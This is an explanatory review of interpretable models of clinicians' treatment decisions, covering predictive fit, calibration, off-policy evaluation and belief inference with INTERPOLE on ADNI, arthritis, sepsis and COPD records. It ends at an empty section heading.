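# Interpretability and predictive fit in clinical decision models: why explanations and accuracy need separate evaluation

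## Models of clinicians' decisions and what makes one understandable

A clinical policy model is a statistical model of how clinicians choose treatments and tests. Researchers fit it to medical records, and it gives the probability that a clinician will order each option next for a patient in a given condition. Some researchers want such a model to describe medical practice, others to standardise it or judge a proposed change to it. They usually rank competing models by how closely the probabilities match what clinicians did. Many of these models also have a form that people can read, such as a short decision tree, but ranking them by accuracy does not show which ones a person would understand.

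### One patient, five visits

In *How Should We Represent History in Interpretable Models of Clinical Policies?*, Matsson, Stempfle and colleagues (2024) illustrate the set-up with an invented patient who has rheumatoid arthritis, an autoimmune disease that inflames the joints. Three drugs are available, alone or in combination: methotrexate, the most common conventional drug; a TNF inhibitor, which blocks one of the body's inflammatory signals; and a JAK inhibitor, which this patient never receives. The clinical disease activity index (CDAI) measures how active the arthritis is, and higher scores are worse.

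| Visit | Age | CDAI | Cancer | Treatment chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 4.7 | no | TNF inhibitor |
| 2 | 66 | 10.5 | yes | methotrexate |
| 3 | 67 | 7.2 | yes | methotrexate |
| 4 | 68 | 8.4 | no | methotrexate and TNF inhibitor |
| 5 | 69 | 9.1 | no | ? |

Age, CDAI and cancer are the observations, and the treatment is the action. The patient's history at visit 5 is everything in the table except the question mark. Because histories grow with every visit, a model usually works from a summary, which researchers call the state. Some summaries keep only the last few visits. Others reduce the whole history to a single row: highest CDAI so far 10.5, cancer at some point, methotrexate at some point, a TNF inhibitor at some point, a JAK inhibitor never.

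The single row is compact, but it loses the order of events. It doesn't show that the TNF inhibitor stopped at the visit where cancer appeared and resumed once cancer was no longer in the record. A rheumatologist would probably find that sequence the most informative part of the table, because TNF inhibitors suppress part of the immune system and doctors are wary of using them in patients with cancer.

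The behaviour policy, written p(action | state), is the probability that clinicians choose each possible next action given the state. Nobody observes it directly, so a policy model estimates it. Because the policy averages over many clinicians and patients, a probability of 0.6 for a drug may mean that every clinician slightly favours it, or that six in ten always prescribe it and the other four never do.

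Policy modelling is easy to confuse with predicting diagnoses and with finding the best treatment. A policy model predicts what clinicians do, so its prediction of a brain scan is correct if the clinician ordered one, whether or not the patient needed it. If clinicians share a bad habit, an accurate policy model reproduces it. A diagnostic model is judged against the patient's condition, so its prediction of dementia is correct if the patient has dementia. Finding the best treatment is the aim of reinforcement learning, a family of methods that search for the policy with the highest expected total reward, where the reward might be survival or a fall in disease activity.

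Pace, Chan and van der Schaar (2022), in *POETREE*, set out to describe how physicians decide, whereas decision-support systems optimise patient outcomes. Hüyük, Jarrett and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining by Imitating*, go further and drop the assumption that clinicians decide well. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from their behaviour, normally requires that the person acted optimally for some goal. Hüyük and colleagues' model, INTERPOLE, allows for a doctor who holds mistaken beliefs about the patient and acts on them imperfectly.

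### Three uses, three things to understand

Matsson, Stempfle and colleagues name three uses for a policy model: explaining current practice, implementing its common patterns, and evaluating new policies. They want an interpretable model for all three, but readers need to understand different things for each use.

Someone drafting a guideline wants to know what doctors do across the whole range of patients, so ideally they should be able to follow the model's calculations from start to finish.

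Implementing a model of clinicians' decisions means turning their common choices into recommendations. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (Matsson, Rao and colleagues, 2025) describes ways to do this. The simplest policy always recommends the treatment that clinicians most often choose for patients in the same state. A less strict version keeps the k most common treatments and rescales their probabilities. For example, if the model gives three treatments probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and k is 2, the new policy gives the top two 0.625 and 0.375 and never recommends the third. Another version recommends whichever of the k treatments had the best average outcome among similar past patients.

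A clinician at the bedside may only need to understand a model's prediction for the current patient well enough to catch an error, rather than understand the whole model. The same paper illustrates why this matters with a neural network that Raghu and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning in 2017 to treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For severely ill patients, the network recommended lower doses of blood-pressure drugs than clinicians gave, and its opacity made the reasons hard to find.

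Policy models, which describe clinicians' decisions, are also used in off-policy evaluation, which estimates how a new policy would perform from records that clinicians made under the old one. In the usual method, importance sampling, the evaluator divides each recorded treatment's probability under the new policy by its probability under the policy model. The evaluator then multiplies these ratios over the patient's visits and uses the product to weight that patient's outcome.

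Suppose the new policy would certainly have chosen the treatment a patient received at each of three visits. If the policy model gives clinicians a 0.5 probability of making that choice each time, the patient's weight is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. If the probability is 0.1 each time, the weight is 1,000, and a few such patients can dominate the estimate. If clinicians never chose a treatment in some state, the records contain no evidence about that treatment in that state.

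Here the reader needs to see where the two policies differ and which facts about the patient the choice depends on. The danger is that the model leaves out a confounder, a factor that affects both the treatment and the outcome. If the arthritis records had no column for cancer, for example, patients without a TNF inhibitor would include people whose doctors withheld it because of cancer, and the drug would look better than it is. Matsson (2025) points out in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Modeling, Evaluating, and Refining Clinical Decision-Making* that no statistical test can rule out such a gap. Somebody who knows the disease has to check which variables the model uses and consider what is missing.

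Nigam Shah, a professor of medicine at Stanford, argues in Stanford HAI's *Should AI Models Be Explainable?* (2021) that careful testing of medical models should be enough without interpretability, since doctors already rely on randomised trials to prescribe many drugs whose workings nobody fully understands. The argument is strong when a model's output can be tested against what happens to patients. It is much weaker when the model is meant to explain clinicians' decisions, because the model is then supposed to provide an account of those decisions.

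### Whole models, single predictions and explanations added afterwards

A small decision tree from Matsson's thesis shows what reading a model involves. It has eight end points, or leaves, and estimates the chance that a patient in an American arthritis registry will change treatment at a visit. The chance is 11% overall, but much higher for patients who were on conventional drugs alone. Among those patients, if disease activity is high, it is 62% for people who have been ill for at most three and a half years and 35% for people who have been ill longer.

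The invented patient can go through the same tree. At visit 5, the previous treatment was a combination with a TNF inhibitor, and the CDAI was 9.1, far below the usual range for "high", which starts above 22. That leads to the largest leaf, where the chance of a change is 4%.

Following that one path explains a single prediction. Understanding the whole model requires taking in all eight leaves and the overall pattern they show, for instance that clinicians tend to change treatment after a period on conventional drugs or on none, especially when the disease is active. Single predictions can be easy to follow even when the whole model is hard to understand. In the 2024 comparison by Matsson and colleagues, a near-optimal tree for treatment changes needed around 30 leaves, which is a lot to hold in mind at once, but the path to any one leaf stayed fairly short.

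At visit 2, the patient was on a TNF inhibitor alone. The tree puts all such patients in one leaf with a 14% chance of a change, and it has no branch for cancer. Readers will find this branch perfectly clear unless they know the drugs, in which case they will wonder why cancer is missing.

A clinician can read the whole calculation in a tree like this by following its branches. Other models are only partly readable. A prototype network, for example, bases its prediction on the patient's similarity to a small set of real past patients. A clinician can look up those patients but can't read the similarity calculation, because a neural network performs it.

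A post hoc explanation describes a model that people cannot interpret directly. The model is often a recurrent neural network, which condenses a patient's history into numbers without evident meaning. After training it, researchers apply a separate method to explain it, for example by scoring how much each input mattered. Pace and colleagues ran this kind of analysis on one of the networks they compared with their own decision trees. An explanation can be plausible, meaning that a clinician finds it reasonable, without being faithful, meaning that it correctly describes what the network computes.

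### Scans in ADNI, treatments in MIMIC

The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a long-running study of people with and without cognitive decline, is one of two sets of records that recur in this field. Hüyük and colleagues used 1,737 of its patients, with visits every six months, to model a single decision, whether the clinician orders an MRI scan. The inputs are a dementia rating (normal, questionable or severe) and the result of any scan at the previous visit, given as the volume of the hippocampus, a brain region central to memory. Pace and colleagues used 1,625 patients and the 2024 comparison used 1,605, so results on ADNI do not all concern the same people.

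These scans may not really have been decisions. ADNI is a research study, and according to its *Protocols, Phases, and Schedules*, participants have an MRI at screening and receive a schedule of events when they enrol. The MRI manual for the study's second phase (ADNI, 2010) schedules scans for new participants at screening, three months later, around month 6 and then at annual visits. A model of ADNI scans may therefore reproduce the study's schedule in addition to any clinical judgement.

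MIMIC is a family of intensive care databases that supports several tasks. Pace and colleagues used eight measurements, such as temperature and white blood cell count, to predict whether each of 4,222 patients would receive antibiotics. *Contextualized Policy Recovery* (2023) also uses antibiotic prescriptions in MIMIC, along with the ADNI scans. The 2024 comparison used records from 20,932 patients with sepsis, divided into four-hour steps. Clinicians set the doses of intravenous fluids and blood-pressure drugs, each grouped into five levels, which gives 25 possible actions.

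### Measuring fit

Predictive fit is how closely a policy model's probabilities match the actions clinicians took in records not used for training. It includes both ranking and calibration.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) can be calculated by pairing every visit where the clinician ordered a scan with every visit where they didn't. It is the share of pairs in which the model gave the scan visit the higher probability. For example, if a model gave probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 to three visits with a scan, and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three without, the scan visit has the higher probability in eight of the nine possible pairs. The exception is 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

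Halving all six probabilities keeps their order, so the AUROC is still 0.89, but the model now predicts scans at a quarter of visits when clinicians ordered them at half. It is no longer well calibrated. A model is well calibrated if, among visits to which it assigns a probability of 70%, clinicians order a scan about 70% of the time. Researchers measure calibration by grouping visits with similar probabilities and averaging the gap between the predicted and actual rates. If 100 visits at 0.8 led to 60 scans, and 100 visits at 0.3 led to 30, the gaps are 0.2 and 0, and their average, called the expected calibration error, is 0.1.

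Some papers instead report the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, coded as 1 or 0. It reflects both ranking and calibration, and lower is better. In the example, the halving raises it from 0.15 to 0.25, the score of a model that always predicts 0.5. Calibration matters for off-policy evaluation because halving a probability in the policy model doubles the weight at that visit.

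### Why fit leaves interpretability open

A program can compute all of these scores from the probabilities and the recorded actions, without any information about who will read the model, so the scores do not measure how well that reader would understand it. In their 2024 comparison, Matsson and colleagues compare their models' fit but do not try to evaluate how interpretable the models are, because "interpretation is strongly tied to domain knowledge".

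In one pattern that Pace and colleagues found in ADNI, a patient whose first visit already establishes dementia gets no further scans. This may look backwards to a lay reader, since the sickest patients go without the test. A neurologist sees that the diagnosis is settled and another scan would add little. The same rule, with the same AUROC, can therefore make sense to one reader and not to another.

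Researchers often estimate interpretability without consulting a reader, by counting the leaves in a tree or the variables in a formula. Size matters, but a tree with eight leaves labelled in drug codes is intelligible only to people who know the codes. Interpretability also depends on what a particular reader knows and needs to find out. Fit, which is how closely a model matches the actions in the record, matters too, since there is little point in understanding a model of decisions that clinicians do not make.

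## Measuring how well a model predicts clinicians' decisions

Until recently, researchers tested readable policy models mainly on two small datasets with yes-or-no decisions. Matsson and colleagues extended the tests to four medical conditions and eight ways of representing a patient's history. In each condition, at least one model of a readable type predicted clinicians' decisions about as well as a recurrent neural network did. Much of that success is because clinicians in three of the four conditions usually repeat the last treatment, so a model can score well by predicting the same treatment again.

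### Four conditions, eight histories

| Condition | Patients | Decision | Options | Median decisions per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected Alzheimer's disease (ADNI) | 1,605 | whether to order an MRI scan | 2 | 3 |
| Rheumatoid arthritis | 4,391 | which class of drug, alone or in combination | 8 | 5 |
| Sepsis | 20,932 | doses of intravenous fluids and blood-pressure drugs | 25 | 13 |
| COPD | 7,977 | doses of intravenous fluids and sedatives | 25 | 18 |

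The patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting narrowing of the airways, were in intensive care. The sepsis and COPD records run in four-hour steps for up to 72 hours. The arthritis records come from an American registry with a suggested visit every six months. Each arthritis patient's sequence starts with their first biologic or targeted drug. Doctors turn to these drugs, which include TNF and JAK inhibitors, when conventional drugs fail.

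Two of the interpretable models, logistic regression and decision trees, need an input of fixed size, so Matsson and colleagues summarised each history by hand. For ADNI they added risk scores, which are point systems with small whole-number weights. Three other interpretable models use the complete history: prototype networks, Pace and colleagues' recurrent decision trees, and contextualized policy recovery, in which a neural network turns the history into the weights of a simple regression for the current visit. Contextualized policy recovery handles only yes-or-no decisions, so they used it only for ADNI. As benchmarks, they trained two neural networks that people cannot interpret, a recurrent one on the complete history and a feed-forward one on the summaries.

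Truncation, one of two common ways to shorten a history, keeps only a window of recent visits. For the invented arthritis patient, a window of three at visit 5 contains the disease activity scores 7.2, 8.4 and 9.1, the cancer entries for the same visits, and the treatments from visits 2, 3 and 4. It leaves out the TNF inhibitor from visit 1, so it shows that the drug was given after the cancer but not that it had been withdrawn.

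Aggregation merges all the visits into one row. The row given earlier for this patient used the maximum, which shows only that the patient had cancer at some point. The sum gives the number of visits with cancer (two) and with methotrexate (three), and the mean gives the share of visits with cancer (40%).

The researchers built seven summaries from these parts: current observations alone, the previous treatment alone, both together, the aggregated history alone, and the aggregated history combined with details from the last one, two or three visits. The eighth representation is the complete history.

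They split each dataset into 64% for training, 16% for validation and 20% for testing. For every combination of model and history, they trained five candidates with randomly chosen settings, kept the one that did best on the validation data and scored it on the test data. They repeated this on five splits of the data and averaged the results. Their main measure is AUROC, which compares two outcomes. For decisions with more options, researchers usually score each option against all the others and average the scores.

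### Near ties at the top

The table gives average AUROC in percent. The ranges cover logistic regression, decision trees, the feed-forward network and, for ADNI, risk scores.

| Model input | ADNI | Arthritis | Sepsis | COPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current observations only | 53.9–56.2 | 58.8–61.7 | 78.2–84.1 | 74.7–78.8 |
| Previous treatment (or scan) only | 52.0–53.9 | 94.7 | 88.0–91.1 | 92.9–95.0 |
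| Both | 53.4–56.8 | 95.6–96.1 | 91.3–94.7 | 94.0–96.0 |
| Both, plus summed history | 63.7–65.8 | 96.1–96.9 | 91.9–95.3 | 94.7–96.7 |
| **Best interpretable model, any input** | 68.7 | 96.5 | 94.9 | 96.8 |
| **Recurrent network, complete history** | 68.0 | 96.8 | 95.7 | 96.5 |

The best interpretable model is contextualized policy recovery in ADNI, a decision tree in arthritis and COPD, and a prototype network in sepsis. The recurrent network's lead is small but probably real in arthritis and sepsis, where the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. In arthritis, for example, the interval is 96.3 to 96.6 for the tree and 96.7 to 97.0 for the recurrent network. The intervals do overlap in COPD, and there is no interval for contextualized policy recovery to compare.

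The layout also slightly favors the interpretable models. Outside ADNI, their figure is the highest of sixteen test averages (two model types with seven summaries each, plus two sequence models), while the recurrent network has a single entry. Choosing the highest of sixteen will inflate the figure somewhat by chance. Even so, the scores are close enough to support the main finding that a model of an interpretable type need not fit much worse.

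Suppose a hospital wants a model of arthritis prescribing. The AUROC is 96.8 for the recurrent network, 96.5 for the tree, 96.2 for the prototype network and 96.1 for logistic regression. The recurrent network therefore orders about three more pairs correctly per thousand than the tree does. The hospital can't tell from AUROC whether that gain is worth giving up a diagram that a rheumatologist can check. It also can't use AUROC to decide between a diagram, a set of similar past patients and a column of weights.

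Poor fit can still rule a model out. The recurrent decision tree scored only 77.0 in sepsis, so it describes practice poorly, however good it looks. But a low score may also result from poor input. Given a good summary of history, logistic regression did considerably better than earlier comparisons had suggested, including the one by Pace and colleagues. A readable model that scores lower than a recurrent network may have received less information.

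### Repeating the last treatment

In arthritis, a model given only the previous treatment predicts rheumatologists' choices with an AUROC of 94.7, regardless of model type. A model given all 33 current observations instead, including disease activity, reaches only 59 to 62. Taken at face value, these figures would mean that rheumatologists' choices barely depend on how the patient is doing.

Suppose that, across 100 visits, 50 patients arrive on drug A and 50 on drug B, and five from each group switch to the other drug. The rule "repeat the last treatment" correctly predicts 90 of the 100 treatment decisions but misses all ten switches.

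AUROC is not much stricter. If a model gives drug A a probability of 0.9 for every patient who arrives on A and 0.1 for every patient who arrives on B, its AUROC is 0.90, with tied pairs counted as half. It is also perfectly calibrated, since 45 of the 50 patients at 0.9 receive A, as do 5 of the 50 at 0.1. Among the ten patients who switched drugs, however, the AUROC is 0, because every patient who changed to A had a lower predicted probability of A than every patient who changed to B.

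The arthritis registry is similar to this example, since patients changed treatment at 11% of visits in the switching tree from Matsson's thesis. Logistic regression and decision trees that used only the previous treatment were also well calibrated in arthritis, with a calibration error of 0.4%, half that of the recurrent network. Good calibration over all visits therefore does not rule out this problem.

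An accurate model of arthritis care has to predict a lot of repeated prescriptions, because doctors usually have no reason to change a drug that works. But somebody drafting a guideline wants to know when doctors abandon a treatment and what they try next, and the visits where that happens have little effect on the average score.

ADNI is the exception, because information about the previous scan gives an AUROC of only 52 to 54 there, barely above guessing. The aggregated history helps, but only as a sum. Logistic regression on the summed history alone reaches 64.4, compared with 56.2 for the mean and 55.6 for the maximum. A likely reason is that adding up how often a patient had a normal, questionable or severe rating gives the number of visits so far, which is lost when the sum is divided by that number to get a mean. Since ADNI schedules many of its scans by protocol, the visit number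 would help predict them even if no clinician ever consulted it. Matsson and colleagues suggest that the modest fit in ADNI may come from differences between institutions and practitioners. The two explanations are compatible, and AUROC cannot distinguish between them.

### Scoring the decisions that change

One remedy is to score the unstable patients separately. Matsson and colleagues divided the sepsis patients into six groups by how fast, on average, their National Early Warning Score 2 changed. This score combines vital signs and is higher for sicker patients. They compared logistic regression, using various summaries of a patient's history, with the prototype network, using the complete history. The table shows the percentage by which logistic regression's AUROC fell below the prototype network's in four of the groups.

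| Input to logistic regression | Improving fast | Fairly stable, improving | Fairly stable, worsening | Worsening fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous treatment only | 10.5 | 7.1 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Previous treatment and current observations | 3.6 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Both, plus summed history | 2.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

When the previous treatment is the only input, the shortfall is largest for patients whose condition is changing fastest, who are also the ones likely to need a change of dose. Adding the current observations removes that pattern. Missing history can't explain all of the remaining two or three percent, because the prototype network can also respond to combinations of inputs, while logistic regression only adds them up.

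Scores can also be broken down by stage of treatment. At the first four-hour step there is no previous dose, so Matsson and colleagues set it to zero for everyone. A model that uses only the previous dose therefore gives all patients the same prediction at that step, and its AUROC is 50. Later in the stay, the previous dose predicts almost as well as the complete history. Matsson and colleagues think that patients may have stabilised by then and that clinicians keep the same treatment running. A single average over the stay hides this change in the model's performance.

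The strictest breakdown includes only the visits where treatment changed. For arthritis, the researchers trained 500 decision trees on each of four summaries and scored them on those visits. The best trees had an AUROC of roughly 55 to 65, compared with up to 96.5 over all visits. The researchers used only one split of the data, so the exact values are uncertain, but a drop of more than 30 points is far too large to be explained by the choice of split. Even good trees therefore predict treatment changes poorly, and these are the decisions a guideline writer cares about most.

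They also compared the treatments the models predicted at those visits. Logistic regression, using current observations and the previous treatment, mostly agreed with the recurrent network. It tended to confuse a rarer choice, a non-TNF biologic combined with a conventional drug, with the more common TNF combination or with conventional drugs alone. Because this comparison is between models, agreement does not prove that either one predicted the clinicians' decisions correctly.

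Separate scores reveal the problem, and Matsson and colleagues address it in *Pragmatic Policy Development* by changing the model. An ordinary decision tree for arthritis splits first on the previous treatment and then repeats many of the same rules, such as those about disease activity, under each drug. They replace it with two trees. The first predicts whether the patient will switch, and the second, trained only on switches, predicts the new treatment. The probability of staying on the current drug is one minus the probability of a switch. The probability of any new drug is the probability of a switch times the second tree's probability for that drug.

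In the switching tree from Matsson's thesis, patients on conventional drugs alone with high disease activity and a fairly short illness had a 62% chance of a change in treatment and a 38% chance of no change. In thethesis's second tree, 55% of switches from conventional drugs are to a TNF inhibitor in combination. The predicted probability of that combination is therefore 0.62 × 0.55, or 34%, and a reader can question the two steps separately.

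Across 50 splits of the arthritis data, the two-tree model had an AUROC of 92.8, against 92.0 for a single tree and 91.8 for a recurrent network. Adding another tree for the first treatment decision raised the AUROC to 94.9 and halved the calibration error. These figures are not comparable with the earlier 96.5 because the patients were selected differently. In sepsis, the two-tree model brought no gain, and the recurrent network still performed better, with an AUROC of 88.1. Clinicians adjust fluids and blood-pressure drugs continuously, so "switch or stay" describes their decisions less naturally.

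### When the model supplies the weights

Off-policy evaluation makes a different demand on fit, because the policy model's probability is the denominator of each visit's weight, the importance ratio:

ρ = p_new(action | state) / p_model(action | state)

The ratios multiply from visit to visit, so small differences between policy models grow. The product of the inverse probabilities over ten visits is about 2.9 if a model gives the recorded treatment a probability of 0.9 at each visit, and about 35 if it gives 0.7.

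Matsson and colleagues calculated these products for the arthritis patients over ten stages. The median product grew much faster when the model used only the previous treatment, with or without current observations, than when it used a fuller history. Yet the inputs differed in AUROC by only about one or two points. An evaluator who chose the policy model by AUROC could easily dismiss the fuller history as unnecessary and end up with much more variable weights.

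The effective sample size shows how much information is lost when patients' weights are uneven. It is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. If nine patients each have a weight of 1 and a tenth patient has a weight of 100, the result is 109² / 10,009, or about 1.2, so the ten patients provide roughly as much information as one. Matsson found an average effective sample size of 3 when evaluating a reinforcement learning policy with data from 779 arthritis patients. That policy allowed only one treatment in each state, so most patients' records did not match it, and a better policy model could not have changed that.

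Zhou, Hanna and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy*, studied policy models that use more history than the decisions depend on. In ordinary importance sampling, the extra history lowers the variance of the estimate in large samples but increases its bias in small ones.

Even irrelevant information can help, because estimating the probabilities of clinicians' choices from the sample can give a more accurate policy value than using the true probabilities. Suppose clinicians choose drug A half the time at random, A always produces an outcome of 1, and the new policy always prescribes A. The policy's true value is 1. In a sample of 100 patients, 60 happen to receive A. With the true probability of 0.5, each of them counts double, and the estimate is 120/100, or 1.2. With the sample's own share of 0.6, the estimate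 is exactly 1. A richer history corrects chance imbalances of this kind within smaller groups of patients, until the groups become too small for reliable estimates. The benefit also depends on the method, and Zhou and colleagues found that extra history increases the variance of marginalised importance sampling, which weights individual state-action pairs instead of whole patient histories.

Calibration matters more here than ranking. Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues (2018), in *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, found that accurate off-policy evaluation depends strongly on calibration, and that neural networks can be badly calibrated on real medical data. A simple model that averages over the most similar past cases gave better-calibrated probabilities and better estimates. Calibration has also helped outside medicine. In *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance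 Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), calibrating the importance weights themselves cut the average error in a policy's estimated value from 2.99 to 0.71 on D4RL, a set of recorded control tasks, and from 0.176 to 0.110 on CartPole, a simulated pole-balancing task.

In the ADNI results, models with similar AUROCs differ more clearly in calibration. Contextualized policy recovery has an expected calibration error of 2.2%, compared with 4.4% for the recurrent network. With current and summed information, risk scores have an AUROC of 63.7 and logistic regression 65.3, but their calibration errors are 10.1% and 2.6%. The larger error is a reason to be wary of using those risk scores as probabilities, even if the point system is convenient at the bedside.

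For the other three conditions, Matsson and colleagues report an error averaged over all the options. Options that clinicians almost never choose pull this average down, because a model can easily be right about them by predicting close to zero. The 0.2% error in sepsis, which has 25 combinations of doses, is therefore weaker evidence that the model predicts clinicians' decisions well than it appears to be.

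Matsson also measured the error in the weights directly in a sepsis simulator, where the true probabilities are known, unlike in real records. Prototype networks produced larger errors than a feed-forward neural network, and the errors grew with the number of stages. An interpretable model with nearly the same AUROC as a neural network may therefore be a worse choice for weighting outcomes, particularly over a long course of treatment.

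### Comparing only fit

Matsson and colleagues compared the models on fit alone because "interpretation is strongly tied to domain knowledge". That is a sound reason not to rank them by interpretability. They had no rheumatologists or intensive care doctors reading the models, so such a ranking would have been guesswork.

They don't abstain completely, however, because their overview of models labels logistic regression, decision trees, risk scores and the three sequence models as interpretable, and the two neural networks as not interpretable. Their main conclusion, that interpretable policy modelling is generally viable, depends on those labels. Without them, the result would only be that several kinds of model fit about equally well.

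The ticks are defensible if they mean that a person can inspect some meaningful part of the calculation. This depends on the model's form and can be checked without a clinician, but it is a much weaker property than being understandable. Logistic regression for arthritis, with 33 observations and eight treatments, has at least 264 weights, and the version in the comparison uses a penalty that shrinks weights without setting them to zero. A doctor can look up any of these weights and still not know why the model favours one drug.

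The recurrent decision trees need further processing before people can read them. Matsson and colleagues found that this processing drastically reduced performance, so they scored the trees without it. The tick for interpretability therefore applies to the processed trees, while the AUROC was measured on the unprocessed ones. Pace and colleagues had proposed these trees because they thought policy learning concentrated too much on imitating decisions and too little on explaining them, but the AUROC is evidence only of how well the unprocessed trees imitate decisions.

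The authors also make one explicit judgement about understanding when they say that the arthritis tree, with around 30 leaves, may be too large to grasp as a whole. That seems reasonable, but it is a claim about readers, and they had set out to avoid such claims.

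## Checking whether a well-fitting model explains the decisions correctly

A policy model can fit the records well and be easy to read, yet explain the doctors' decisions incorrectly. This happens when two different accounts of the doctors' thinking predict the same decisions, so accuracy can't show which is right. This is a problem of identifiability, or whether the data can distinguish one account from others that predict the same behaviour.

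Suppose a patient has an even chance of being ill, and a doctor can repeat a test that gives the wrong result 40% of the time, for ill and healthy patients alike. A hasty doctor knows these error rates and declares the patient healthy once 69% sure. A misinformed doctor waits until 90% sure, but believes the test misses only 20% of ill patients.

| Doctor | Believed chance that an ill patient tests negative | Belief in health at the start | After one negative test | After two |
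|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasty | 40% | 50% | 60% | 69% |
| Misinformed | 20% | 50% | 75% | 90% |

A healthy patient has two negative tests with probability 0.6² = 0.36, and an ill patient with probability 0.4² = 0.16. The hasty doctor therefore puts the probability that the patient is healthy at 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or 69%. The misinformed doctor uses 0.2² = 0.04 for the ill patient and gets 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.04), or 90%. Both stop after two negative tests, and their records look the same.

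It takes many tests to tell the two doctors apart from mixed results. If both apply their thresholds strictly, they declare the same patients healthy at the same visit as long as no patient has had three positive tests. They differ, for example, after the sequence positive, negative, positive, negative, positive, negative, negative. The misinformed doctor is then 91% sure the patient is healthy and stops testing, while the hasty doctor is only 60% sure and tests again.

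A hospital that wanted more careful diagnoses would need to know whether its doctor was hasty or misinformed. Teaching the true error rates would not change the hasty doctor's decisions, because that doctor already knows them. The misinformed doctor would start waiting for six negative tests in a row, because five give a belief of only 88% under the true rates.

### Beliefs and borders in INTERPOLE

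The misinformed doctor comes from a simulation that Hüyük and colleagues used to test their model, INTERPOLE. It describes the change in a doctor's belief from one visit to the next with this formula:

b_new(s′) ∝ Σ_s b(s) × T(s′ | s, a) × O(z | a, s′)

Here b(s) is the doctor's current belief that the patient is in condition s. T is the chance that the patient moves from s to s′ after action a, and O is the chance of seeing result z if the patient is now in s′. To get the new belief in s′, the model multiplies each current belief by the chance of moving to s′, adds up the products, and multiplies the total by O. The sign ∝ means the model then rescales the beliefs to add up to 1. In the example, nobody recovers or falls ill between tests, so T has no effect and the formula reduces to the calculation above.

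T and O are the doctor's beliefs about the disease and the test, and they may be wrong. The misinformed doctor's O has a false-negative rate of 20%, but the test's actual rate is 40%.

A second formula turns the belief into a decision:

π(a | b) = exp(−η‖b − μ_a‖²) / Σ_a′ exp(−η‖b − μ_a′‖²)

Each action has a mean vector μ_a, a point in the same space as the beliefs. The doctor is most likely to choose the action whose point is nearest the current belief, so the border between two actions is halfway between their points. If "test again" is at an 80% belief that the patient is healthy and "declare healthy" is at 100%, the border is at 90%. The number η controls how consistently the doctor chooses the nearer action. At a belief of 75%, a doctor choosing between these two actions tests again with a probability of 77% if η is 10, and almost always if η is 100.

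In ADNI, where the conditions are normal functioning, mild cognitive impairment and dementia, a belief is a point in a triangle with one condition at each corner. A line across the triangle separates the beliefs that lead to ordering a scan from those that don't, and a patient's history is a path through the triangle that a clinician can follow.

The conclusion about the doctor depends on how the model is fitted. A two-stage method first estimates the test's accuracy from the recorded results, then fits the border to the resulting beliefs. It finds the true error rate of 40%, calculates that the doctor was 69% sure after two negative tests, and classifies the doctor as hasty. INTERPOLE estimates the beliefs and borders jointly, by searching for the values of T, O, the initial belief and the mean vectors that make the recorded results and decisions most probable together. The fitted model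 can therefore include a mistaken belief about the test if that belief makes the decisions easier to explain. But the same O also has to account for the test results, so the true error rates still have some influence on the estimate.

### Checking against a simulated doctor

Hüyük and colleagues compared INTERPOLE with four other methods in two simulations, one with a doctor who understood the test and one with the misinformed doctor. A recurrent network predicted decisions without representing beliefs. Two-stage imitation estimated the test's accuracy and then fitted the same kind of borders as INTERPOLE. Two versions of inverse reinforcement learning inferred a reward instead of borders. One estimated the test's accuracy before inferring the reward, and the other estimated both together.

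Stopping error measures how far off a model is in predicting when the doctor stops testing. Belief mismatch measures how far the model's beliefs are from the doctor's at each visit, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match. The table gives belief mismatch in thousandths, so if a model estimates the misinformed doctor's belief at 69% when it is 90%, the mismatch for that visit is about 124.

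| Method | Stopping error, informed doctor | Belief mismatch, informed doctor | Stopping error, misinformed doctor | Belief mismatch, misinformed doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 5.91 | none | 2.22 | none |
| Two-stage imitation | 6.34 | 42.7 | 3.80 | 83.2 |
| Two-stage inverse reinforcement learning | 6.41 | 42.7 | 3.46 | 83.2 |
| Joint inverse reinforcement learning | 5.42 | 26.1 | 3.12 | 84.9 |
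| INTERPOLE | 5.38 | 0.6 | 2.14 | 3.8 |

With the informed doctor, the stopping errors range only from 5.38 to 6.41, with margins of error from 0.69 to 1.80, so the methods may not differ on this measure. The belief mismatches vary much more, from 0.6 to 42.7, although the largest figure is uncertain by 34 either way. Joint inverse reinforcement learning almost equals INTERPOLE on stopping time, and its probabilities for each action are also close to the doctor's, yet its beliefs are more than forty times as far off as INTERPOLE's. An evaluator who looked only at predictions would have had little reason to prefer one of these two models to the other.

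For the misinformed doctor, INTERPOLE correctly estimated the threshold for declaring a patient healthy at about 90%. Two-stage imitation estimated it at about 70%, which is the hasty doctor's threshold. The recurrent network predicted stopping times about as well as INTERPOLE but provided no explanation.

Belief mismatch compares the beliefs a model infers with the doctor's true beliefs, which the researchers know only because they simulated the doctor. ADNI contains ratings and scans but no record of what any clinician believed, so Hüyük and colleagues could report only predictive fit for it. The five methods had AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.61 on ADNI, and INTERPOLE had 0.60.

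They nevertheless drew conclusions from the beliefs that INTERPOLE inferred in ADNI. They classed 6.5% of patients as having a belated diagnosis, meaning that a clinician did not order a scan the model had predicted as likely, and a later scan then led to at least 90% certainty. They also judged that 19% of scans may have been unnecessary, because no result would have changed the inferred belief by much. These criticisms of clinicians depend on the part of the model that nobody has been able to check. ADNI's protocol could also explain both patterns, since a scan required by its schedule may look unnecessary and a visit with no scheduled scan may look like a delay.

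### What the simulations take for granted

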